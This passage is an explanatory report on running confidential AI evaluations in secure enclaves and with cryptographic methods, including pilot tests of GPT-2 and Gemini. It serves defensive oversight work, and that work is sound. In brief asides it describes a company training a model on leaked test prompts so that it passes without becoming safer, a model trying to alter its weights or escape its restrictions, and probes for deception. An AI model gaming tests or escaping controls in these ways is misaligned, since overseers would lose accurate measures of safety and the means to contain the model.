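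The chip puts the measurements in an attestation report and signs it. The operator can't forge the signature, but it could save a genuine report and show it again after changing the software. To prevent this, each user sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and accepts only a report that contains it. The report also includes a public key that the enclave created when it started. Data encrypted with that key should be readable only inside that enclave.

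This last step may be less secure than it sounds. A report identifies the software on a server but not where the server is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of seven ways of tying a report to a connection, and that none reliably stopped a connection meant for a genuine server from ending at a compromised machine.

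A measurement is a long number that by itself shows the enclave is running some fixed program, but not which one. Reproducible builds connect the number to source code that people can read. Programmers arrange the software so that anyone who compiles the public source code gets the same file, bit for bit, and therefore the same measurement. An auditor can compile the code and compare the measurements itself, or rely on somebody who has. If the operator has substituted other software, one honest person who publishes the mismatch is enough to expose it.

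Nobody outside the chip company can rebuild the lowest layers, because the chip's firmware is closed-source. But every customer gets the same firmware, so an operator can't use it to target one auditor. Outsiders can't exactly reproduce Google's operating system for enclaves either, because each build uses private signing keys, but its source code is public and outsiders have validated the build process.

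The source code also has to be safe. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave's operating system should have its keyboard, screen and remote login disabled, because otherwise an administrator could log in and change the program after the chip had signed the report.

### One test from launch to deletion

Suppose an auditor has a thousand secret questions for a company's chatbot. With PySyft, the OpenMined software that also handles remote queries, the test goes like this:

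1. The company gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The auditor gathers the questions and the scoring code.
2. One of them rents a server with an enclave and starts it with the agreed software. Whoever does this pays the bill and gains one privilege, the power to switch the enclave off.
3. Each party requests an attestation report and compares the measurements with the values it expects. Neither has to rely on the other's check.
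4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each party can supply a mock model or mock benchmark for the other to practise on.
5. Each party uploads its code and its secrets through an encrypted connection.
6. Each party reads the other's code, apart from any permitted redactions, and approves or rejects it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both parties, as they agreed beforehand.
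8. The host shuts the enclave down. The chip destroys the memory key, and with it any way of reading what was in the memory.

Some systems store the encrypted secrets outside the enclave and control which software can use the keys. In Google Cloud's *Create your first Confidential Space environment*, a guide to its service for joint computations, two parties each keep their encrypted data and a key in their own account, and the joint program gets permission to decrypt the data. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a similar arrangement for companies whose models run on other people's machines. A key service releases the model's key only to software whose attestation report matches the company's policy.

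### Why an enclave alone does not make a test double-blind

An enclave hides data from the computer's operator, but not from the other people using the enclave. If the company wrote the program inside it and the auditor sent in the questions, the program could pass them to the company. The attestation report would still be genuine, even though the program it certified leaked the questions.

Both parties can solve this by reading the program before they send anything in. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with the "Millionaires' Problem", in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short public program that accepts two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the measurement, then enter their balances.

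This works because both parties can read the program. But in an AI audit, the company's code and the auditor's scoring code are often secret too, so each party would have to approve a program it isn't allowed to read.

Trask and colleagues propose a way around this. Any secret program can be broken down into functions so basic that they aren't secret. The code that runs a language model mostly calls public libraries such as PyTorch, for example to add or multiply tables of numbers. The company's secret is which functions it calls and in what order. The company can therefore black out the sensitive lines, as long as software in the enclave confirms that they call only functions from an agreed list. The list includes addition but excludes opening a network connection or writing data to a place from which it could leave the enclave. The auditor can redact its scoring code under similar rules.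 A tool called syft-restrict performs these checks.

The list blocks other routes out of the enclave, but the result still has to leave. An auditor could try to use hidden scoring code to encode pieces of the model in what looks like a score, using only arithmetic. Limiting the size of the result would help, because a hundred numbers can't hold billions of weights. A company's hidden code could likewise encode some of the test questions in the model's answers, but that does no harm if only the auditor receives the answers.

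The list is also hard to apply to a commercial model. When Trask and colleagues tested Gemini, replacing all of Google's own functions with public ones was too much work, so the auditor agreed to go ahead with some code that nobody outside Google had checked.

### Attestable Audits

In the procedure above, only the two parties learn that the test was sound. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system in which the public can check too. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and the questions. The system then has three steps:

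1. **Preparation.** If the model is too big for the enclave, its owner can shrink it there by storing each weight less precisely. The enclave issues a signed statement that links the hash of the small model to the hash of the original.
2. **Audit.** The owner uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a closed-off area, so that neither party's code can tamper with the rest of the system. It outputs a single combined result and signs a statement that ties this result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions.
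3. **Use.** Members of the public use the model inside an enclave, which first checks that its hash matches the audited one. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking the model, the audit result, the prompt and the reply.

The statements from the preparation and the audit go into a public registry called a transparency log. Anyone can look them up, but the hashes they contain reveal neither the model's weights nor the test questions.

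The third step would stop a company from submitting a cautious model for the audit and selling a permissive one. A user who received a harmful reply could also show a regulator that an audited model had produced it. The company would have to run its whole service in enclaves, which is a lot to ask, but Apple is doing something similar to protect its users' privacy. Lugani and Narjala (2026) write in *Verifiable, private AI* that Apple is extending its Private Cloud Compute service to Google's cloud, using Intel and NVIDIA enclaves.

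The signed statement from the preparation step shows that the small model came from the large one, but not that the two behave alike. A regulator that approved the large model after testing the small one would be relying on an approximation of the large model's behavior.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, a service in Amazon's cloud, with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and repeated the test on ordinary processors and on a GPU.

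| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU without an enclave, weights at higher precision | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

By Schnabl and colleagues' own figures, the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as a GPU. Their summary gives the second figure as 21.7, but that is the cost of an ordinary processor relative to a GPU.

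Processing 100,000 tokens takes 15 hours in the enclave, compared with eight minutes on the GPU. Most of the slowdown came from running without a GPU, which Nitro Enclaves could not use. The enclave was only 10% slower than the same number of cores outside an enclave, but it cost twice as much because it needed a larger machine.

The prototype had no real secrets to protect, since anyone can download Llama 3.1 and the benchmarks. It shows that the procedure works, but not that companies and auditors would trust it with something valuable.

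### Protecting the model from the hospital

A hospital needs a copy of a model to test it, and MedPerf's new version on Google Cloud addresses this problem. Mitchell reports that the test now runs in Google's Confidential Space, on machines that combine Intel TDX with NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The hospital can't read the model's code, and neither the other participants nor Google can read the scans. The system has to prove that it is running approved code on the right kind of hardware before the program can access the scans.

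The manufacturer of the tumour model might now agree to a test at 30 hospitals that it would otherwise have refused. But the hospitals lose a protection they have in ordinary federated evaluation, where the scans never leave the building. Here, the scans and the model both go to Google's data centre. The encryption may or may not persuade a hospital's lawyers to accept this.

An earlier MLCommons prototype allowed the enclave to run in the cloud or on the data holder's premises. An enclave at the hospital would keep the scans there and still hide the model, but the hospital would need suitable hardware.

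Hiding the model also weakens one of the hospital's defences. Its IT department can inspect an ordinary container for code that would send data out, but it can't inspect code it isn't allowed to read. The hospital has to rely on the enclave's software to block network access and limit the results.

Researchers in the FeTS brain-tumour project already use the system. Mitchell mentions a model that reached 95% accuracy at one institution and 63% at another, a gap that using an enclave would not help explain.

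### Signals from inside a model

A model's replies can't settle every safety question, because the model may have an ability it doesn't show or dangerous knowledge that its developer tried and failed to remove. Evaluators look for these in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing a reply. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, warns that without deeper access, outside evaluators and governments may soon find it hard to verify claims about loss of control.

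AI companies have a good reason not to release raw activations, which is that they can give away the weights. In the simplest kind of layer, the outputs *y* are weighted sums of the inputs *x*:

*y* = *Wx*

where *W* is the table of weights. If *x* contains 4,000 numbers, an evaluator who saw the inputs and outputs for 4,000 sufficiently different tokens could solve the equations for every weight in the layer. That is only a few pages of text.

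*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, aims to give evaluators useful signals without giving them the model's weights. The model runs in an enclave, and evaluators request certain analyses of its internal workings through a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface". A controlled exit limits what leaves the enclave, and so how much of the model anyone could reconstruct. For instance, an evaluator might ask how strongly a pattern associated with deception is present and receive one score instead of thousands of activations. The proposal describes three ways to deploy the system, each dividing trust differently, so that more companies might agree to take part.

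According to the proposal, the enclave hardware is ready for use. But the interface is only a design, and nobody has shown that it gives evaluators enough to work with. An evaluator who finds unexpected behaviour may need an analysis the interface doesn't offer, and the company would then have to decide whether to allow it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a solid academic consensus that deeper access allows more outside scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can make this access possible. It adds that existing arrangements across the field lag behind what is technically feasible.

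### What the protection costs now

Enclaves add much less overhead on GPUs than the Nitro prototype suggests. Asad and Grunseid ran models on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, with the protection on and then off, keeping everything else the same. They work for Confidential.ai, a company that may have a commercial interest in low overhead figures.

| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| One GPU, standard software | 34% to 39% |
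| One GPU, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Model with 229 billion weights, four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| The same model, eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training a model, eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

The protection hardly slows the calculations themselves. The delay comes from communication, because every instruction that the main processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, a small model took 4.51 milliseconds per step to generate text without protection, and each step required about 185 instructions. The expected delay is therefore

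185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

Asad and Grunseid measured a delay of 2.28 milliseconds, which lengthened each step by half. Software that bundles the instructions avoids most of this delay. With several GPUs, the encrypted traffic between them adds a further delay that software can reduce but not remove.

The loss is proportionally larger for short answers. On eight GPUs, it was 14% when the model wrote 256 tokens per answer and about 1% when it wrote 2,048. A multiple-choice benchmark would therefore have a larger percentage loss than one that asks for essays.

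An auditor could tolerate any of these slowdowns. Even at a 39% loss of speed, a ten-hour test would take a little over 16 hours. The slowdown matters more to a company that runs its whole service in enclaves, as Attestable Audits requires.

Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long an enclave takes to start or to produce its attestation report. They also used only one server, but the largest models need several. Connecting servers is harder in confidential mode because GPUs cannot exchange data directly with the network and must use a slower route. Trask and colleagues say their next step is enclaves that span many servers.

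### Whom the parties still have to trust

An enclave reduces the number of people who could cheat, but not to zero.

| Trusted party | What it has to do | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Keep the signing keys secret and write sound firmware | Outside reviews, and the same firmware for every customer |
| Cloud operator | Guard the servers and not conspire with the chip maker | An operator with no stake in the result |
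| Attestation service | Check the reports honestly | Checking them oneself, or using a second service |
| Authors of the enclave's software | Leave no holes in it | Public source code and reproducible builds |

Trask and colleagues argue that the chip maker and the cloud operator would have to collude to read the data or fake the result. This is reassuring only if they are separate companies with something to lose. On AWS Nitro, Amazon both supplies the hardware and runs the cloud. In the Gemini test, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation reports. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that having Google sign and verify the reports required extra trust in the company.

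Lugani and Narjala, who lead Confidential Space at Google, announced in June 2026 that customers could have Intel's own service verify the reports instead. The check is then independent of Google, but not of Intel, which also makes the chip.

Honest companies also make mistakes. Google and Intel spent five months in 2025 looking for flaws in parts of TDX and found five vulnerabilities and 35 smaller weaknesses and possible improvements, according to Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature*. Intel has fixed all five vulnerabilities. The review suggests that the companies are diligent, but also that other flaws remain.

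Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several makers, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the result more trustworthy but increases the risk to the secrets, since a flaw in any one of the enclaves could expose them.

### When the operator can touch the machine

Software updates can fix many flaws, but several published attacks depend on physical access to the server. In September 2026, researchers announced that they had broken current Intel and AMD enclaves. An attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to the machine, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). On Intel's system, an untrusted machine could then pass the attestation check.

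The chip makers mostly treat such attacks as outside their responsibility. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), published after an earlier attack, kept them "out of scope", meaning that Intel doesn't promise protection against them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) took the same position and ruled out a fix. AMD has made at least one exception. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates against another physical attack that the company also considered out of scope. SecurityWeek reports that Intel has urged customers to protect their machines physically.

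This advice is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, which has guards and cameras and little reason to attack its own customers. The advice is of little use to an auditor whose test runs in the model owner's data centre, because the owner controls both the software and the building. A determined owner could read the test questions. If it could also fake the attestation, the auditor would have no proof that the agreed test had run.

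Some plans for AI oversight depend on this arrangement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes tests in which the model stays with its developer and the developer can't see what the inspector is testing. It estimates that the method could be feasible in one to four years, but warns that nobody knows how well current enclaves resist a hostile host, and that new AI chips may be necessary.

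If the auditor is worried only that its questions will slip into the company's training data by accident, an enclave in the company's own building is a good solution, because tampering with a server is a deliberate act. If the auditor suspects that the company wants to cheat, or if the questions are hazardous, the test should run in a data centre that neither party controls. The auditor should also confirm the location in person or through someone it trusts, because the attestation report doesn't state where the server is.

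## What have trials with AI companies shown so far?

OpenMined, the non-profit behind PySyft, has tried enclave testing with two AI companies, Anthropic in 2024 and Google in 2026. Both companies volunteered, so the trials can show whether the method works between cooperating organisations, but not how well it would work with a company that wanted to cheat.

### A rehearsal with public data

In 2024, OpenMined worked with Anthropic and staff from the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. They wanted to find out whether two organisations could agree on a test, run it in an enclave and both keep control of it. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues write in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that, to their knowledge, nobody had tried this before with NVIDIA's H100, the first GPU to support enclaves.

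Both organisations used public material rather than Anthropic's own models or confidential questions. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had released in 2019, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions and answers.

Each organisation kept its material on its own server, along with a mock version. The enclave was a third machine, in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA ran the services that checked its attestation. A researcher wrote the test code using the mock versions and submitted it with rules for what could enter and leave the enclave and how the code could run. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code. The enclave then received the real model and questions, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

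Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the model and the questions into the enclave, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. Beers and Toner write, much less precisely, that running the evaluation took "under two hours".

The 4% figure means little for a real audit, because answering five questions with GPT-2 is hardly any work for an H100. The 28 minutes also exclude the time each organisation needed to get permission to take part. Trask and colleagues wanted to assess that delay, among other things, but published no figure for it.

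The trial couldn't test whether the organisations would trust the enclave with anything valuable. It also protected less than a real test would need to. The outside researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, which a company would want to hide for a commercial model, and Anthropic could read the institute's test code.

Beers and Toner were more impressed, concluding that a government body and an AI company can jointly negotiate and control an evaluation. That seems fair for a small evaluation. They also wrote that evaluating the largest models would take a lot of engineering but that the basic research problems were already solved. This was premature, because Trask and colleagues still listed open research questions, including whether the timing of messages between GPUs in a large cluster could leak information about a model. Beers and Toner work at Georgetown University's Center for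 Security and Emerging Technology. In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined thanks the centre for its early funding and support.

### Two outside tests of Gemini

Google took part with a model whose weights were actually secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August 2026 that outside evaluators were testing one of Google's Gemini models in an enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit launched in January 2026, ran the first test, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own afterwards.

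The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google had described it as the fastest and cheapest in the Gemini 2.5 family and made it generally available in July 2025. The participants call it "frontier class", which overstates the standing of a budget model more than a year old. But its age matters little for a trial of secrecy, because Google had never released the weights.

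AVERI took its prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots run by MLCommons, the consortium that also developed MedPerf. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version. Its prompts are meant to draw dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable replies from a chatbot in 12 categories, including violent crime, suicide and privacy. Each prompt is a single message that gets a single reply. Some prompts are for practice, and others stay hidden.

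For the Gemini test, AVERI used prompts from a reserve set that no model had processed. The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. If Google's developers saw a prompt asking for help with a bomb, they could train Gemini to refuse that wording, and it would pass the test without becoming any safer when a user asked in other words.

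The Singapore institute wrote its own prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Trask and colleagues give almost no other details about this test in their 2026 report on the trials.

An enclave can protect prompts only once the evaluator encrypts them, so until then their secrecy depended on the people who handled them. AILuminate came out of a working group that anyone could join. Ghosh and colleagues include staff from Google and Google DeepMind, and one of the project's three chairs works at Google. Trask and colleagues write that the suppliers of the reserve prompts worked under strict non-disclosure terms, and that the prompts were "not shared broadly" within the working groups, so a few members may have seen them.

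### Who held what

The test ran on one Google Cloud server with an Intel TDX processor and one H100 GPU. Google's software ran the model and exchanged data with the test program through a channel inside the machine, without using a network.

The parties used PySyft to check the enclave's attestation and approve each other's code before the test ran. In AVERI's test, the secrets and tasks were divided like this:

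| Item | Google | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's weights | Supplied them | Could not see them |
| Prompts | Could not see them | Encrypted them and held the key |
| Gemini's replies | Could not see them | Decrypted and read them |
| Software that runs Gemini | Wrote it | Could inspect only part of it |
| Attestation report | Signed and verified it | Relied on Google's services |
| Grades | Received a confidential report | Graded the replies |

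Trask and colleagues do not say who launched the enclave for either test, so it is unclear who could have switched it off. If Google launched it, Google could have interrupted the test, but could hardly have timed the interruption to avoid a bad result, because it couldn't see the replies.

AVERI's staff graded the replies themselves. A group of specialised AI models normally grades AILuminate replies, and people check only a small percentage of the grades. Human grading made the trial simpler, because AVERI did not have to put a secret grading program into the enclave and convince Google that it was harmless. But the results may not be comparable with AILuminate's published grades.

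Human grading also happens outside the enclave's protection. Attestation can show which software produced the replies, but not whether AVERI judged them fairly. A developer normally wants to read the prompt and the reply, either to dispute a grade or to fix the problem, but Google couldn't read them. AVERI could describe the kinds of prompt that Gemini handled badly, but the more detail it gave, the more of the test it would reveal.

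### Where AVERI had to trust Google

Isaac and colleagues state without qualification that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but the technical report by Trask and colleagues lists three weaknesses, each of which left AVERI relying on Google to some extent.

The most important limitation is that AVERI accepted parts of the software that runs Gemini without being able to check them against PySyft's list of approved functions. This software had to handle the prompts in readable form so that the model could answer them. If a hidden function had copied the prompts to somewhere they could leave the enclave, the approved list would not have stopped it. The rest of the enclave's software might have, because it is supposed to block outgoing messages.

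The second weakness is that AVERI could not reproduce the enclave's operating system from its public source code. AVERI could confirm that the server was running a version for which Google had published a measurement. But it had to rely on Google's claim, backed by outside validation of the build process, that this version was built from the public code.

The third weakness is that Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, although Google also owned the model under test. The 2024 rehearsal was better in this respect, because Anthropic supplied the model while Microsoft ran the cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation. This is probably the easiest of the weaknesses to fix, since Google now lets customers use Intel's verification service instead.

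Despite these weaknesses, the enclave protects well against accidental contamination. Contamination would require the prompts to escape from an encrypted machine designed not to release them, which is very unlikely to happen by accident, even if some of the machine's code is unchecked.

The method gives weaker protection against a deliberate attempt to read the prompts. Isaac and colleagues expect it to be particularly useful for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. Those evaluators will often have prompts that could help an attacker, so they should ask Google to close the gaps in protection before testing.

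### A test without a published result

Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical report for the "methodology and findings". In that report, Trask and colleagues describe the methodology but give no findings about Gemini. They also don't give the number of prompts or the share of unsafe replies. According to MINT Research's summary of AVERI's own account, AVERI gave Google a confidential report containing qualitative findings and some small-scale figures.

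This is reasonable for a pilot meant to test the method, and Google might not have agreed to anything more public. But it means outsiders can't use the trial to judge how safe Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is.

Even a published score would have been hard to interpret without the number of prompts. If a model gives no unsafe replies to 50 prompts, its true rate of unsafe replies to prompts of that kind could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 prompts without an unsafe reply, that upper limit falls to 0.3%.

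Outsiders also have to rely on the participants for information about the trial. All 30 of the technical report's authors work for the five organisations that took part, and half list Google as an affiliation. Andrew Trask, the lead author, lists both Google and OpenMined. OpenMined names Google among PySyft's early funders and supporters. AVERI has kept more distance. Its head, Miles Brundage, said it took no payment for the work, and its policy is to refuse cash from leading AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's.

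Because of these ties, it would be useful for people with no stake in the method to repeat the trial. The ties give little reason to doubt the authors' account, especially since the authors themselves reported nearly all of the trial's known weaknesses.

### What each side risked

The main achievement of the 2026 trials is that organisations trusted the enclave with real secrets. Trask and colleagues had said the method's success depended on this kind of trust, and the 2024 rehearsal could not provide evidence of it. Google's security and legal staff approved the use of secret weights. MLCommons and the Singapore institute both let unreleased prompts run on a server in Google's cloud. The second test shows that a government body was willing to take the risk too.

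The evaluators, however, took a larger risk than Google. Google's weights never left its own cloud, where the company keeps many other secrets. The evaluators still risked less than they do whenever they send prompts through an API.

No company in these trials put secret weights in an enclave that another company runs, which would have been a harder test of confidence. The model that Anthropic let run in Microsoft's cloud was GPT-2, which anyone can download.

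AVERI and the Singapore institute could read their own prompts and every reply, so the trials also did not involve an auditor who could not see the test data. The version of MedPerf that runs in enclaves is more relevant to the regulator with the tumour model.

### Larger models and agents

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues note that leading models are growing beyond trillions of weights. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights would need 1,000 gigabytes, or at least 13 such GPUs. A server usually holds eight, so the enclave would have to extend over two or more servers, with encrypted connections between them. The researchers plan to try this next, together with a way of running tests that hides the model's architecture from the evaluator.

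The trials also did not test an agent, meaning a model that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out a task in many steps. AILuminate's original version covers only single exchanges. An agent is harder to test in an enclave because its tools are programs that both parties would have to approve. Some tasks also need access to websites or other computers, while the enclave's secrecy depends on blocking the network. The auditor could put imitation websites and target computers inside the enclave, but the parties would then have much more software to review.

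Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make tests of highly capable models safer. If a model tried to alter its own weights or escape the restrictions on it, they write, the software would no longer match the attestation and the machine would stop immediately. The trials did not test this. It would probably require changes to the system, because the procedure they describe measures software only as it loads. A later change would go unnoticed unless something measured the software again.

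### Lawyers and code reviewers

Trask and colleagues think the main obstacle to double-blind tests is now "the procedural overhead and human coordination required for legal agreements and code review", rather than the amount of computing the tests require.

They are probably right about the computing, although their estimate that the enclave adds less than 5% comes from NVIDIA's 2023 measurements, not from the trials.

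There is little evidence about how much human work these trials require. In the 2024 rehearsal, discussion and approval took up nearly all of a 28-minute call, but the rehearsal involved only five public questions. For the Gemini tests, the researchers do not report how long the legal agreements took, how many people reviewed the code or how much code there was. It would be especially useful to know whether the Singapore test took less work than AVERI's. If it did, much of the work may need to be done only once; otherwise, every new evaluator will face the same delay.

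Their own account also points to a third obstacle, engineering. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code because rewriting it would have taken too much work, and no legal agreement can reduce that work. The problem may recur with each new model if the company writes new code to run it.

The long-term aim is to make checking an enclave as simple as looking for the padlock that browsers show beside a secure web address. Participants in the 2024 call had asked for something like this because the software showed them too much technical detail. A browser can show a padlock because every website uses the same few standard protocols, which experts have checked in advance. AI companies and auditors could do something similar by agreeing on a standard test program. Reviewers would check the whole program once, then review only the parts that had changed for each new audit.

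## Can cryptographic proofs replace trust in the hardware?

AVERI's test of Gemini could only be as secure as the Intel and NVIDIA chips it ran on. Cryptographic methods rely instead on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time.

A tiny version of the tumour model is enough to show how they work. Suppose the model uses two measurements of a growth. It multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 5, adds the results, and flags the patient if the total is 40 or more. The weights, 3 and 5, are the manufacturer's secret. A hospital has a patient whose measurements are 4 and 6, and these are the hospital's secret. The patient's score is

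3 × 4 + 5 × 6 = 42

so the model flags the patient.

### Multi-party computation

With multi-party computation, the manufacturer and the hospital can calculate this score together without showing each other their numbers. A common version uses additive secret sharing, which splits a number into random pieces, called shares, that add up to it. To keep the shares small, this example keeps only the last two digits of every result. The number 42 could then be split into 24 and 18, or into 95 and 47, which add up to 142. A single share reveals nothing about the original number.

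Adding secret numbers is easy, because each party just adds its own shares. Multiplying them takes some random numbers prepared in advance. To multiply the manufacturer's 3 by the hospital's 4:

1. The manufacturer receives the random numbers 27 and 80, and the hospital receives 58 and 86. The numbers are random except that 80 + 86 ends in the same two digits as 27 × 58. A neutral helper can hand them out, or the parties can generate them with a separate protocol.
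2. The manufacturer subtracts 27 from its weight and sends the result, 76. The hospital subtracts 58 from its measurement and sends the result, 46.
3. The manufacturer calculates 80 + 27 × 46 = 1,322 and keeps 22. The hospital calculates 86 + 76 × 4 = 390 and keeps 90.

The shares 22 and 90 add up to 112, and subtracting 100 leaves 12, the product of 3 and 4. The hospital has seen the 76 but doesn't know the 27, so any weight from 0 to 99 is still possible.

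Repeating this for 5 × 6 with new random numbers might give the manufacturer 2 and the hospital 28. Each party adds its two shares, which gives the manufacturer 24 and the hospital 18. These two totals add up to 42.

The parties should keep these shares separate, because two exact scores are usually enough to work out both weights. Still working on shares, they compare each score with 40, compare the answer with the hospital's diagnosis, and count the correct answers. The regulator then receives both shares of the count and learns, say, that the model was right about 183 of 200 patients. Comparing secret numbers takes many more messages than adding or multiplying them, which is one reason the method is slow for large models.

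The basic version hides the weights and the records but does not prove that the parties followed the protocol. If the hospital added 10 to its share of the count, the model would seem to be right about ten more patients than it was. Stronger versions can detect a party that breaks the protocol, but they require more computation.

### Homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption, one party encrypts its data, another calculates on the encrypted data, and only the first can decrypt the result. In a well-known scheme called Paillier, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum, so cubing an encrypted number triples the number inside. The hospital sends the manufacturer its encrypted measurements, and the manufacturer calculates

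Enc(4)<sup>3</sup> × Enc(6)<sup>5</sup> = Enc(3 × 4 + 5 × 6) = Enc(42)

The manufacturer sees neither the measurements nor the score. The hospital decrypts the score and never receives the weights, but it could cheat by sending invented measurements of 1 and 0, for which the score would equal the first weight. The manufacturer could prevent this by returning only the final yes or no, but that requires a more powerful and much slower kind of homomorphic encryption.

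This method proves nothing either. The manufacturer could use better weights in the test than in its product, and the regulator has to trust the hospital to report the decrypted results accurately.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment stops the manufacturer from switching models. It has to be hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the weights, and binding, so that the manufacturer can't later claim that it contains different ones. One standard type uses two public numbers, *g* and *h*, and a secret random number for each weight:

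*C*<sub>1</sub> = *g*<sup>3</sup>*h*<sup>*r*<sub>1</sub></sup> and *C*<sub>2</sub> = *g*<sup>5</sup>*h*<sup>*r*<sub>2</sub></sup>

The arithmetic is modulo a very large prime. Any other weight could have produced the same *C*<sub>1</sub> with a different random number, so the commitment is hiding. It is binding because nobody knows a practical way to find that other random number.

The manufacturer publishes *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub>. The regulator then sends the measurements 4 and 6, and the manufacturer replies with the score, 42, and the number *s* = 4*r*<sub>1</sub> + 6*r*<sub>2</sub>. The regulator checks that

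*C*<sub>1</sub><sup>4</sup> × *C*<sub>2</sub><sup>6</sup> = *g*<sup>42</sup>*h*<sup>*s*</sup>

If the manufacturer had used any weights that gave a different score, it could not have found an *s* that passed this check. The regulator now knows that the score came from the committed model, but still doesn't know the weights. A full zero-knowledge proof would hide the score too and show only that it was at least 40.

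However, the manufacturer needs to know the measurements to produce the proof. A zero-knowledge proof therefore hides the model from the auditor, but the model owner still sees the test.

| | Multi-party computation | Homomorphic encryption | Commitment and zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the manufacturer see the patient's data? | No | No | Yes |
| Can the other party see the weights? | No | No, if it gets only yes or no | No |
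| Is there proof that the agreed model ran? | Not in the basic version | No | Yes |

The manufacturer and the hospital could get all three protections by using multi-party computation to produce a zero-knowledge proof together, but this would add the overhead of both methods.

### What TRUCE measured in 2024

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) compares the overhead of several ways to test a model on a private benchmark. The TRUCE platform, from Microsoft Research India, offers five arrangements, depending on whom the parties trust. The model owner can receive the questions through its API, the benchmark's owner can run an openly available model, or a third party can receive both the model and the questions. If the parties trust nobody with the model or the questions, they can use an enclave or EzPC, a multi-party computation system.

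The researchers timed three of these arrangements on H100 GPUs. The last column shows how much data the two parties' machines exchanged, calculated from the researchers' totals.

| Model | Trusted third party, per case | Enclave, per case | Multi-party computation, per case | Data exchanged in multi-party computation, per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, which classifies images | 0.55 ms | 0.58 ms | 0.33 s | 0.3 GB |
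| BERT-Base, which classifies text | 1.37 ms | 1.61 ms | 1.3 s | 0.8 GB |
| Llama 2, with 7 billion weights | 53.0 ms | 53.5 ms | 12.3 s | 39 GB |

For Llama 2, the enclave added 1% to the running time, while multi-party computation took about 230 times as long. The full test of 5,153 passages would take less than five minutes with a trusted third party and almost 18 hours with multi-party computation.

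Rajore and colleagues call the cryptographic overhead "tractable", which is fair for the computing time. But the test would also require exchanging about 199,000 gigabytes of data, which would take 18 days over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. Their two machines had a connection of 24 gigabits per second.

The figures for VGG16 are more encouraging for the regulator. If a brain scan had 150 slices and each needed as much computing and transmission as one VGG16 image, 100 patients would take about an hour and a half of computing and about 11 hours of transmission at 1 gigabit per second. This estimate is rough, because a model that outlines tumours needs more computation than one that names the object in a photograph. But it suggests that a manufacturer and a hospital could test a small medical model overnight without disclosing the weights or the scans to each other.

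EzPC has two limitations that matter for an audit. Both parties have to know the model's architecture, and the system assumes that they follow the protocol honestly.

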